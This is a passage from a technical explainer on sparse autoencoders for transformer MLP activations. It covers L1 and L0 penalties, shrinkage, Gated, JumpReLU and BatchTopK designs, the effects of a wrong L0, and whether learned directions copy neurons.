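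Overlap also means several combinations of units may reconstruct the same vector equally well. The L1 penalty favours the combination with the smallest total activation, which can be a single direction spread over several neurons or a single unit that merges two features.

### What a value of λ means

The L1 penalty only works if something fixes the scale of the activations, so Bricken and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, doubling a direction's length and halving the unit's activation would halve the unit's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

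The alternative is to include the length in the penalty. In an April 2024 update to its training method, Anthropic replaced $\lambda\sum_i f_i$ with

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2 .$$

Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths can vary freely during training. Anthropic's team believed this was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, and fewer than 1% of their units were dead at the end of training without resampling. They changed several other things at the same time and didn't test each one separately. However, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also found in *Jumping Ahead* that they could stop resampling units in one type of SAE once they switched to this penalty.

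Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are hard to compare even when the decoder lengths are fixed. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the $n$ entries of the vector, which is equivalent to summing it and multiplying $\lambda$ by $n$, so the one-unit threshold becomes $n\lambda/2$. With their 512 neurons, a coefficient of 0.004 gives a threshold of about 1.02. With a summed error, the same coefficient would give a threshold of 0.002 and almost no sparsity.

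The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the data. If all the activations are twice as large, a threshold of $\lambda/2$ removes a smaller fraction of them. Anthropic rescales each dataset so that its vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, which is meant to make $\lambda$ have the same effect for transformers of different sizes. With that scaling, the suggested default is $\lambda = 5$, reached by raising $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training.

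### Choosing λ

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active and makes the reconstruction worse. To choose a value, researchers train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and plot L0 against a measure of reconstruction quality. Squared error is one such measure, but it treats every part of the activation vector as equally important to the transformer. A common alternative is to measure how well the transformer predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.

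If the transformer's average prediction loss is $L$ normally, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ with the reconstruction inserted and $L_0$ with a vector of zeros inserted, the loss recovered is

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L}{L_0-L}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. For example, if the loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with zeros and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE scores 79%.

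Bricken and colleagues report that their main SAE, with 4,096 units, recovered 79% of the loss. Their SAE with 131,072 units and an L1 coefficient of 0.004 recovered 94.5%. They warn against reading either number as the share of the layer they had explained. They expect a long tail of rare features, so the last few per cent of the loss may take far more units than the first 79%. They also didn't think all their units were monosemantic or interpretable, and a unit contributes to the loss recovered even if no one can say what it responds to.

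The percentages of loss recovered also depend on the baseline, which replaces the MLP activations with zeros. This may damage the model unusually badly and make any reconstruction look good by comparison, so Bricken and colleagues consider the percentages overestimates. In informal experiments whose data they didn't publish, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages. I would therefore use loss recovered to compare SAEs on the same layer, and not rely much on the absolute percentage.

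Anthropic's April 2024 update includes such a comparison. Its SAEs all have 131,072 units and train on MLP activations, some from a one-layer transformer and some from one layer of a four-layer transformer.

| λ | One-layer model: L0 | One-layer model: loss recovered | Four-layer model: L0 | Four-layer model: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 98.3% | 264.0 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 96.4% | 69.9 | 92.9% |
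| 10 | 20.1 | 91.4% | 26.5 | 88.4% |

In the one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active units to a fifth and raises the unrecovered loss from 1.7% to 8.6%. The same $\lambda$ gives quite different values of L0 in the two models, despite the rescaling.

Such a table doesn't show which row to choose. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score based on the total information needed to describe the data and the SAE, but it didn't match how interpretable the units seemed, so they combined several measures with manual inspection. Anthropic picked the coefficients whose units proved most useful for later analysis, because the training losses at different values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable.

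L0 can be unstable. Anthropic once trained an SAE for twice as long with half as many units, and L0 fell by 30% even though the squared error and the L1 term changed by less than 1%. A researcher who wants a particular L0 can let software adjust $\lambda$ during training until the SAE reaches it, as *SynthSAEBench* does for its L1 SAEs.

The average L0 also doesn't show which units are active. An L0 of 20 could come from thousands of units that each fire occasionally, or from 20 units that fire on every token while the rest are dead. Arpit and colleagues count only the first case as the kind of sparse representation researchers want, so people check how often individual units fire as well as L0.

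### Shrinkage

The soft threshold removes weak activations, but it also lowers strong ones. Lowering an input of 3 to 2.5 doesn't increase sparsity, because the unit is active at either value. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. In the one-unit example with $\lambda=1$, an input that is always 1 is reconstructed as 0.5, although the unit could reconstruct it exactly.

Checking whether reconstructions are shorter than the inputs isn't a fair test for shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction is usually shorter even when nothing has biased it. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead ask what single factor would best correct the size of all the reconstructions. Their measure is

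$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]},$$

and dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ minimises the squared error. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. The one-unit example gives $0.25/0.5=0.5$. On the neuron activations of a small one-layer model, they found that SAEs trained with the standard L1 recipe had $\gamma$ below 1, and that it fell further as $\lambda$ rose.

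*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes another test, which keeps a trained decoder fixed and searches for the non-negative activations that best reconstruct each input. For ReLU SAEs trained with L1, the search tended to raise the activations, as we'd expect if the penalty had pushed them too low.

The L1 penalty shrinks an SAE's activations, but it also seems to affect the directions the SAE learns, which rescaling the activations after training cannot undo. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each unit. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the standard SAE and their improved design remained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* similarly reports that even the best activations for a fixed decoder closed only part of the gap between ReLU SAEs and a design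 without an L1 penalty. Because the penalty seems to affect the learned directions, it is relevant to how those directions compare with neurons.

### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

In a ReLU encoder, a unit's pre-activation determines both whether it fires and how strongly. Suppose the pre-activation is about 3 when the unit's feature is present, but interference sometimes raises it to 0.5 when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 stops the unit from firing in the second case, but also reduces its activation to about 2.5 in the first. A unit with a separate threshold could output zero for pre-activations up to 0.5 and leave larger ones unchanged.

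The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separates the decision from the estimate:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathbb{1}\big[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{mag}})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{mag}}$ are two sets of pre-activations, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the gate is positive and 0 elsewhere. Both sets use the same encoder directions, with a different scale and bias for each unit, so there are few extra weights.

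The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}$. The on-off step has no gradient, so the main reconstruction error cannot train the gate through that step. The training loss therefore adds a second reconstruction error, computed from the positive gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder, which trains the gate to turn on when a feature is present. Freezing the copy stops these shrunken values from influencing the dictionary, and performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze it.

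Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computation to train, so the standard SAEs in the comparison had 50% more units. The Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1, and at many sites they needed half as many active units to recover the same loss. The difference may partly reflect weak, unhelpful activations in the standard SAEs. The researchers point out that pruning these after training would lower L0 with little computation.

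Fewer active units didn't clearly mean more interpretable ones. In a blinded study, people rated 342 units as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). The Gated units scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so the result doesn't establish that they are better.

*Jumping Ahead* simplifies the idea. A JumpReLU unit has one pre-activation $z$ and its own learned threshold $\theta$:

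$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With shared encoder directions, a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to this design. The new step is to train with an L0 penalty, even though it provides no useful gradient for the threshold $\theta$. For a single token, moving $\theta$ slightly usually leaves the loss unchanged. Over a large set of tokens, it changes how many lie above the threshold, so the average loss varies smoothly with $\theta$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. If keeping the unit active on those tokens reduces the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises, and otherwise it falls. In the one-unit case, the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, as in the table above. The L0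 penalty does not shrink the activations that remain.

"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, each with about 131,000 units, on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0 (the average number of units active per token), the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the Gated ones, and as well as or slightly better than the TopK ones. Randomly chosen units from the three types seemed similarly interpretable. More units fired on over 10% of tokens in the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in the Gated ones. These units tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the JumpReLU units.

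### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It computes every pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. L0 is $k$, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. When *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* repeats its search for better activations on TopK SAEs, the activations no longer tend to rise, which suggests the shrinkage is gone.

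The drawback is that TopK allows the same number of active units on every token, whether the token is a comma or a word with several relevant meanings. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that instead keeps the $n\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. The average is still $k$ per token, but one token can have many more active units than another.

This creates a problem after training, since a token's activations shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The solution is to average the smallest surviving activation across batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. The trained SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE in which all units share one threshold.

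BatchTopK reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did at every $k$ in the comparison. It also had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but when the reconstructions replaced the original activations in the language model, it did better than JumpReLU only at $k=16$. *SynthSAEBench* treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent and as the best current designs.

### When L0 is wrong

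All these designs solve shrinkage, but someone still has to choose L0, either directly or through $\lambda$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this choice has a right answer, and that a wrong L0 changes which directions the SAE learns. Researchers usually plot sparsity against accuracy and treat the choice as a matter of preference between the two.

One experiment used artificial data built from five feature directions at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present per input, and the first feature tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another SAE was initialized at the correct answer and trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its units drifted away from the correct directions, and the units for the other four features each picked up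 a positive component of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the components became negative.

A simplified case shows how the unit for one feature can learn part of another feature's direction. Suppose feature A is present on half of all inputs, and feature B is present on 80% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without. Both have strength 1, and the SAE allows so few active units that none fires for B. On inputs without A, the best constant guess for B is 0.2, which the decoder bias can supply. On inputs with A, the best guess is 0.8. The unit for A can supply the difference by adding 0.6 of B's direction to its own, which reduces the squared error. If B were equally common with and without A, adding B's direction would not reduce the error. If B were rarer with A, the unit would learn a negative amount of B's direction.

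Negative components may be the more serious problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a unit for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of the feature for Harry Potter.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, some units mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every unit mixed features. This mixing couldn't be detected from the reconstruction error, which was 2.73 for the trained SAE at an L0 of 5 and 4.88 for an SAE with the true feature directions and the same L0 limit. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

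This weakens the usual comparison between SAE designs, which plots reconstruction error against L0. When L0 is too low, the correct dictionary would score worse than one that badly mixes features. The gains reported for Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs are real improvements in reconstruction, but they don't show that the learned directions are closer to the transformer's own features.

Whether L0 falls or rises during training also affects which directions an SAE learns. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 still learned the correct directions, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. This favours recipes that begin with many active units, like that of He and colleagues, or that raise $\lambda$ slowly from zero.

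Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it indirectly, using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. If units mix the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more, which raises this average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen by their method coincided with the best performance on sparse probing, a test of how well a few units can predict a labelled property of the text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

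I find the toy result convincing within its limits, because training starts from the right answer and still moves away from it. The conclusion about real SAEs is less certain, because it depends on the indirect measure and on the assumption that a transformer's activations are sums of a definite set of nearly orthogonal features. The experiments also mostly use BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An L1 SAE with too large a $\lambda$ also has too few active units, but the penalty distorts its directions in other ways too.

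### Is L1 still in use?

Researchers still train L1 SAEs, but recent projects tend to use alternatives. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty on MLP activations. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, as do two projects outside language, *VFUSE* (2026) on virulence and *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025). These examples are not a survey of the field, but Anthropic has also moved in this direction, with a 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs.

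L1 SAEs remain useful as a baseline, and *SynthSAEBench* still included them in 2026. They also matter for reading the older literature, because Bricken and colleagues used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty in all their comparisons between SAE units and neurons. The penalty could have influenced how often units matched neurons.

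## Why the learned directions differ from the neurons

The easiest way for an SAE to reconstruct MLP activations would be to copy them, with one SAE unit for each neuron. The dictionary would then be the list of neurons in a new order, and nobody would learn anything from it. Whether training avoids this solution depends mainly on the L1 penalty and on which neurons fire together.

### The copying solution

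An SAE on ReLU activations can reconstruct them perfectly by passing each neuron's value through a separate unit. Unit $j$'s encoder and decoder directions have a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and all biases are zero. Any remaining units can stay off.

Copying needs a small adjustment for other nonlinearities. The model in Nanda's replication uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17. If every entry of $\mathbf{b}_d$ is −0.17, then $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d$ is never negative and copying works, but almost every unit is active on every token.

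However, reconstruction error alone doesn't favor the neurons. We can choose any 512 directions at right angles to each other and give each one two units, one for positive projections and one for negative ones. These 1,024 units also reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. With $\lambda=0$, an SAE with 4,096 units therefore has infinitely many dictionaries with zero reconstruction error, and most of them are meaningless.

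As a control, Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary with no L1 penalty on the residual stream of Pythia-410M. They edited the model's activations one unit at a time until it completed a sentence as if the sentence had named a different person. This took fewer edits with sparse dictionaries than with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The dictionary trained without the penalty didn't have this advantage.

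### What copying costs

When two dictionaries both reconstruct the activations perfectly, the L1 penalty favors the one with the smaller total activation, averaged over the data.

Suppose the joint activity of a layer's two neurons is usually a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, so it is a valid decoder direction. To reconstruct the vector (3, 4), copying the neurons takes one unit at 3 and another at 4, for a total activation of 7. A single unit along (0.6, 0.8) needs an activation of only 5. With $\lambda=1$, the soft threshold lowers each active unit by 0.5, and the full loss, including the resulting reconstruction error, is 6.5 for copying and 4.75 for the learned direction.

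Now suppose the neurons fire separately, giving vectors such as (3, 0) and (0, 4). Copying costs 3 and 4, and no other dictionary can do better. If we leave out the decoder bias, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sum_i f_i\ \ge\ \Big\lVert\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\rVert_2=\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$$

for any perfect reconstruction with decoder directions of length 1. The total activation can't be less than the length of the vector, and it equals that length only when every active unit points exactly along the vector. When a single neuron fires, the vector lies on that neuron's axis, so the cheapest unit is a copy of the neuron. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is of little use here, since the closest it comes to (3, 0) is (1.08, 1.44), which leaves a squared error of 5.76.

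A wide SAE doesn't have to choose between the two solutions. With three units, it can copy both neurons and also learn the shared direction:

| Activation vector | Total activation with two neuron copies | Total activation with the copies and a unit along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 7 | 5.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The vector (4, 3) isn't a multiple of the shared direction, but representing it with that direction at 3.75 and a copy of the first neuron at 1.75 still gives a lower L1 penalty than using copies of both neurons, because the activations sum to 5.5 instead of 7. The shared unit can therefore reduce the penalty even when the ratio between the neurons varies. We should also expect some SAE units to copy neurons that often fire when few others are active.

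TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their hard limit on active units also discourages copying the neurons. Copying takes one active unit for each active neuron, so a TopK SAE that allows 32 active units can't copy a vector in which 100 neurons are active.

### Directions spread over many neurons

The saving grows with the number of neurons that share a direction. If a direction of length 1 is spread evenly over $k$ neurons, each of its non-zero entries is $1/\sqrt{k}$. At strength 1, copying those neurons costs

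$$k\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}=\sqrt{k},$$

while a single SAE unit costs 1. Two neurons give a ratio of 1.41, and 100 neurons give a ratio of 10. No direction in a layer of 512 neurons can exceed $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$.

Bricken and colleagues examined an SAE unit that responds to Arabic script and found that 27 neurons have entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value in its decoder direction. If the direction were spread evenly over 27 neurons, the ratio would be about 5.2. The real entries are probably uneven, but the ratio is still at least 2.7, because each of the 27 entries contributes at least 0.1.

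The three entries of the Arabic unit that are largest in magnitude are negative, which complicates the comparison. A neuron's value can't fall below zero, so a negative entry means the unit lowers the neuron's value from the level set by the decoder bias and the other units. The $\sqrt{k}$ formula still applies if the copying SAE starts from the same decoder bias and has two units per neuron, one to raise its value and one to lower it. An SAE with 4,096 units has enough units for this.

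Using one unit per feature gives a lower L1 norm than copying the neurons only when few features are active at once. When many are active, their contributions to each neuron partly cancel, so the L1 norm from copying grows more slowly than the number of active features. Suppose $s$ features are active at strength 1, each with a random direction spread over all 512 neurons. Copying the neurons gives an L1 norm of about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512\, s/\pi}\approx 18\sqrt{s}$, while one unit per feature gives $s$. With 20 active features, the norm is about 81 for copying and 20 for one unit per feature. The two are equal at about 326 active features, far more than the 20 to 100 active units in the SAEs that Anthropic trained on its one-layer model.

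The learned directions can differ from the neurons even without superposition. In a two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues, two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. When only one feature is active at a time, the L1 penalty would be 1.41 times as large for the neuron directions as for the feature directions. An SAE unit spread over many neurons is therefore evidence that the activity is distributed, but not that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

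A lower L1 penalty doesn't prove that the transformer uses a learned direction. Suppose two unrelated features each have their own neuron and sometimes occur together by chance, giving the vector (1, 1). Two SAE units that copy the neurons represent this vector with an L1 penalty of 2, but a third unit along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ reduces the penalty to 1.41. If the SAE has units to spare, the penalty favors adding one for the combination, even though the network processes the two features separately.

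One of the larger SAEs trained by Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred units that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as physics texts. They considered whether the transformer represents "the" and "physics" separately and the L1 penalty pushed the SAE to merge them. But they expected at least some of the merged units to match features in the transformer, because it benefits from representing the combination. With only the two separate features, the transformer could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics texts can predict physics nouns more sharply.

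### More units than neurons

In an SAE with 4,096 units trained on a layer of 512 neurons, at most 512 units, or one in eight, can have a neuron of their own. The other 3,584 must either share a neuron with another unit or point in a direction that isn't a single neuron's. Bricken and colleagues report that 168 of the 4,096 units never fired on 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Excluding these leaves 3,636 units, at least 3,124 (86%) of which can't have their own neuron.

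Two units can share a neuron's direction in the decoder but have different encoder directions, so that one fires on the neuron's activity in Korean text and the other on its activity in HTTP requests. Both would point along the neuron, but neither would fire every time the neuron does. The counting argument therefore rules out a separate neuron for every unit, but doesn't limit how many units point along some neuron.

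The argument that units outnumber neurons also applies only to units that fire. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP layers, many units outside the early layers never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many units as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for their automatic scoring method. Those active units could then be fewer than the neurons, and each could in principle match a different neuron. Each unit could also match a different neuron in the 512-unit SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, where only the loss comparison gives a reason to expect units that aren't copies of neurons.

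### When an SAE can find the true directions

The penalty comparison explains why an SAE learns directions other than the neuron axes, but these may not be the directions the transformer uses. Sparse dictionary theory gives conditions under which the two should match. It assumes that every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed list, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries.

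Even if somebody gave us $D$, we might not be able to recover $\mathbf{z}$. Consider four neurons and four features, each with a direction spread over two neurons:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,0,1,1),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0,1,0,1).$$

Features 1 and 2 together set all four neurons to 0.71, and so do features 3 and 4. Both pairs use two units at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is the same for both. Shi and colleagues state the general rule that no decoder, however complex, can distinguish two patterns of features that produce the same activation vector.

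A condition called the restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\le\lVert D\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $\mathbf{z}$, with $\delta$ well below 1. In words, any small group of directions must be nearly at right angles. To see why this helps, suppose that two different codes with $k$ active features each give the same activation vector. Their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and $D$ maps it to zero. If the property holds for $2k$ entries, the difference itself must be zero, so the codes were the same after all. In the example above, the difference is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which $D$ maps to zero, so the property fails.

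Under suitable versions of this condition, an optimisation method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector can recover the code exactly. Shi and colleagues report that this method needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of active features. A single linear map that has to read every combination of active features accurately needs a number of neurons that grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of active features.

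With an SAE, $D$ is unknown too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set out four conditions under which training should settle on nearly the same directions and codes every time:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The training data cover the space of activations densely enough.
- Features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
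- Features occur in varied enough combinations.

The last condition is needed because if features 1 and 2 always occur together at equal strength, the activations contain only the sum $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$, and the two separate directions cannot be recovered from the data. A single unit along the sum would also have a smaller L1 penalty.

Checking the third condition for every group of directions is infeasible, because a dictionary of 4,096 directions has about $10^{54}$ groups of 20. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the restricted isometry property only for groups formed by pooling the active units of two observed vectors. They report that dictionaries from their modified SAEs approximately meet this weaker condition.

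According to Nelson and colleagues, standard SAEs fall short of the theory in three ways. First, their activations can't be negative, while the classical results allow coefficients of either sign. A standard SAE therefore needs two units to represent both ends of a scale, and their directions are nearly opposite, which counts as almost complete overlap under the classical conditions. Second, researchers rarely check whether a learned dictionary satisfies anything like the restricted isometry property. Third, the encoder is probably too simple to find the best sparse code.

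The overlap condition looks hard to satisfy for MLP activations, because two directions with a cosine of $c$ force $\delta$ to be at least $c$, and related units, such as the three base64 units, have very similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues had expected features to spread out evenly to avoid interference. They now suspect that features cluster because they have similar effects on the output. For example, two features that both predict base64 characters should change the neurons in similar ways.

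Even meeting all four conditions would show only that training is repeatable. Nobody can directly check whether an SAE has found the transformer's own features, but Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between training runs as a prerequisite. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse.

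There may be no single correct dictionary to recover. Cunningham and colleagues expected that a correct dictionary might show up as a bend in the plot of sparsity against reconstruction error, where adding more active units suddenly stops reducing the error. Their curves were smooth, including one for an MLP layer, and they took this as some evidence against a unique decomposition.

### The limits of a one-step encoder

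An SAE encoder computes all its activations in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that this method is guaranteed to find the right code only if all the dictionary directions overlap very little.

Their alternative is based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in several steps:

1. Find the direction with the largest dot product with the input.
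2. Use that dot product as the unit's activation, and subtract the unit's contribution from the input.
3. Repeat with what is left.

If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the input's dot products with the earlier directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=(0.8,0.6)$ are 0.8 and 1. Matching pursuit picks unit 2 and subtracts $\mathbf{d}_2$, which leaves nothing for unit 1 to explain, so unit 1 stays off. A one-step encoder can't subtract $\mathbf{d}_2$ before computing unit 1's activation, so it has to rely on tilted encoder directions to keep unit 1 off.

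Costa and colleagues compared their method with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. With dictionaries of 1,000 directions, their method reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level they tried. With 10 active units, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-step SAEs levelled off. Their method's dictionary contained more overlapping directions, but the ones it chose for any single image overlapped less. They conclude that one-step SAEs implicitly favour directions that are nearly at right angles.

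The MNIST images also illustrate the copying problem, because each input entry is the brightness of one pixel. Most of the SAEs learned pen strokes rather than single pixels, while the ReLU SAE learned directions that look like whole digits. The comparison of L1 penalties would suggest whole digits, since one whole-digit unit needs less total activation than several stroke units, though Costa and colleagues don't test that explanation. MNIST images are very different from MLP activations in a language model, so the results are better evidence about the encoder than about what it would find in an MLP layer.

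The encoder's limits don't explain why the learned directions differ from the neurons. Neuron axes are at right angles to each other, so a one-step encoder handles copies of neurons perfectly well, and a bias toward directions with little overlap would, if anything, make those copies more likely to be learned. But the limits can prevent the learned directions from matching the transformer's own features when those features overlap.

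### A copied neuron can have several meanings

An SAE that copies a neuron seems to find nothing new. This would be harmless if the neuron had a single meaning, but an SAE can also copy a polysemantic neuron exactly and have no way to improve on it. Bricken and colleagues' example of polysemanticity without superposition shows how this can happen. In the example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D. The model predicts better if the neuron fires for both A and B (a loss of 0.69) than if it fires for A alone (0.82).

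Without the neuron, the loss would be $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The neuron reduces the loss by exactly the entropy of its on-off state, a measure of how unpredictable the state is. This entropy is highest when the neuron is on half the time. If A made up 70% of inputs and the other three features 10% each, the loss would be about 0.33 if the neuron fired for A alone and 0.44 if it fired for A and B. But language has many features that are each present on only a small fraction of tokens, and a neuron that fires for just one of them is nearly always off. Adding a second rare feature then increases the entropy, so the pressure towards polysemantic neurons should be stronger than in the four-feature example.

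This argument applies to models that predict tokens. SAEs minimise squared error, and Bricken and colleagues note that this avoids the same pressure on the SAE's own units. But the encoder's only input is the model's activations. In the example, the activation vector is 1 for both A and B, so every SAE unit has the same activation for both. More units, a different $\lambda$ or a better encoder can't change this. The loss is lowest with one unit that copies the neuron. That unit is sparse and reconstructs the activations perfectly apart from shrinkage, but it responds to two unrelated things.

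Bricken and colleagues trained models to have only one active neuron at a time. Every activation vector in these models lies on a neuron axis, so copying the neurons reconstructs the activations with the lowest L1 penalty. An SAE trained on them would probably reproduce the neurons, including their mixed meanings.

An SAE can separate A from B only if some other neuron responds differently to them. Suppose a second neuron is at 0.5 for A and at 0 for B, so the activation vectors are (1, 0.5) and (1, 0). If the SAE copies both neurons, the L1 penalty is 1.5 on A and 1 on B. A unit that points along A's vector lowers the penalty on A to 1.12, and the second unit can still point along (1, 0) for B. A one-step encoder can separate A and B with the encoder directions (0, 2.24) for A and (1, −2) for B, each of which gives exactly zero on the other feature.

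The second unit's decoder direction still points exactly along the first neuron, but the unit now responds only to B. A decoder direction that matches a neuron therefore doesn't show whether the unit has all of the neuron's meanings or just one.

The separation gets harder as the difference shrinks. If the second neuron activates at only 0.1 for A, a separate unit for A saves less than 0.1 in total activation, and using that unit for something else may reduce the SAE's loss more. The encoder weights on the second neuron would also have to be about 10 in magnitude, so any unrelated activity in that neuron would affect the two units ten times as strongly.

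## Testing whether an SAE unit copies a neuron

An SAE unit copies a neuron if it fires when the neuron fires and changes only that neuron in the reconstruction. A unit can meet one condition without the other, as the unit above that responds only to B does. Researchers therefore compare decoder weights, activity and effects on the model's predictions.

### Comparing the weights

In an SAE on MLP activations, a unit's decoder direction has one coefficient per neuron, so the simplest test is to sort the coefficients by size. A copy has one coefficient of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 can reach 0.1 in magnitude, and in a random direction over 512 neurons about 12 do. The sign also matters, since a unit with a large negative coefficient for a neuron can't be a copy of it.

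The size of a coefficient depends on the scale of the neuron's activations, so it can be misleading. Suppose neuron P fires only on Arabic text, at strength 0.5, while neuron Q fires on every language except English, at strength 5. A unit that reconstructs both neurons on Arabic text points along (0.5, 5), which becomes (0.10, 0.995) at length 1. Its larger coefficient belongs to Q, although P is the neuron that fires on the same tokens as the unit. Multiplying P's activations by ten, which a ReLU layer allows, would make the two coefficients equal.

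To compare thousands of units, we need to reduce each list of coefficients to one or two numbers. Neel Nanda did this in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). For each unit, he squared the decoder coefficients and computed the top neuron's share of the total and the combined share of the next nine. He used the decoder because he expected it to be closer to the feature's true direction than the encoder, which also has to avoid interference. The top neuron's share is the square of its cosine with the unit, so a share of 0.35 means a cosine of $\sqrt{0.35}\approx 0.59$. Squaring discards the sign, and the shares depend on the neurons' scales just as the coefficients do.

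Nanda also computed the kurtosis of each unit's coefficients, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate. Statisticians usually subtract 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. For $n$ coefficients $d_j$ with an average near zero and squares that add up to 1, this excess kurtosis is

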